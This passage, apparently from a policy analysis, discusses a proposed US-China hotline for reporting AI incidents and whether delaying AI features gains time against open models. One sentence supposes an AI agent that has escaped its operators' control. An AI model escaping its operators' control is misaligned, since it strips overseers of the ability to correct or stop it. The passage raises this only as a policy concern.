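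The two governments have kept talking despite this. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua reports that China's commerce ministry called for better use of an existing AI dialogue in the same statement that condemned the American restrictions. A hotline cannot delay a feature, but either government could use it to warn the other about an agent that has escaped its operators' control. Both have reason to want such warnings even while their companies compete.

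Incomplete enforcement can also be useful. If a Chinese open model matches a withheld ability four months later, American companies still gain four months for work such as repairing vulnerable software. Withholding a feature would gain no time if outsiders can build it from a free scaffold and an existing model. In that case, payment checks and website rules would probably do more good than an agreement among developers.
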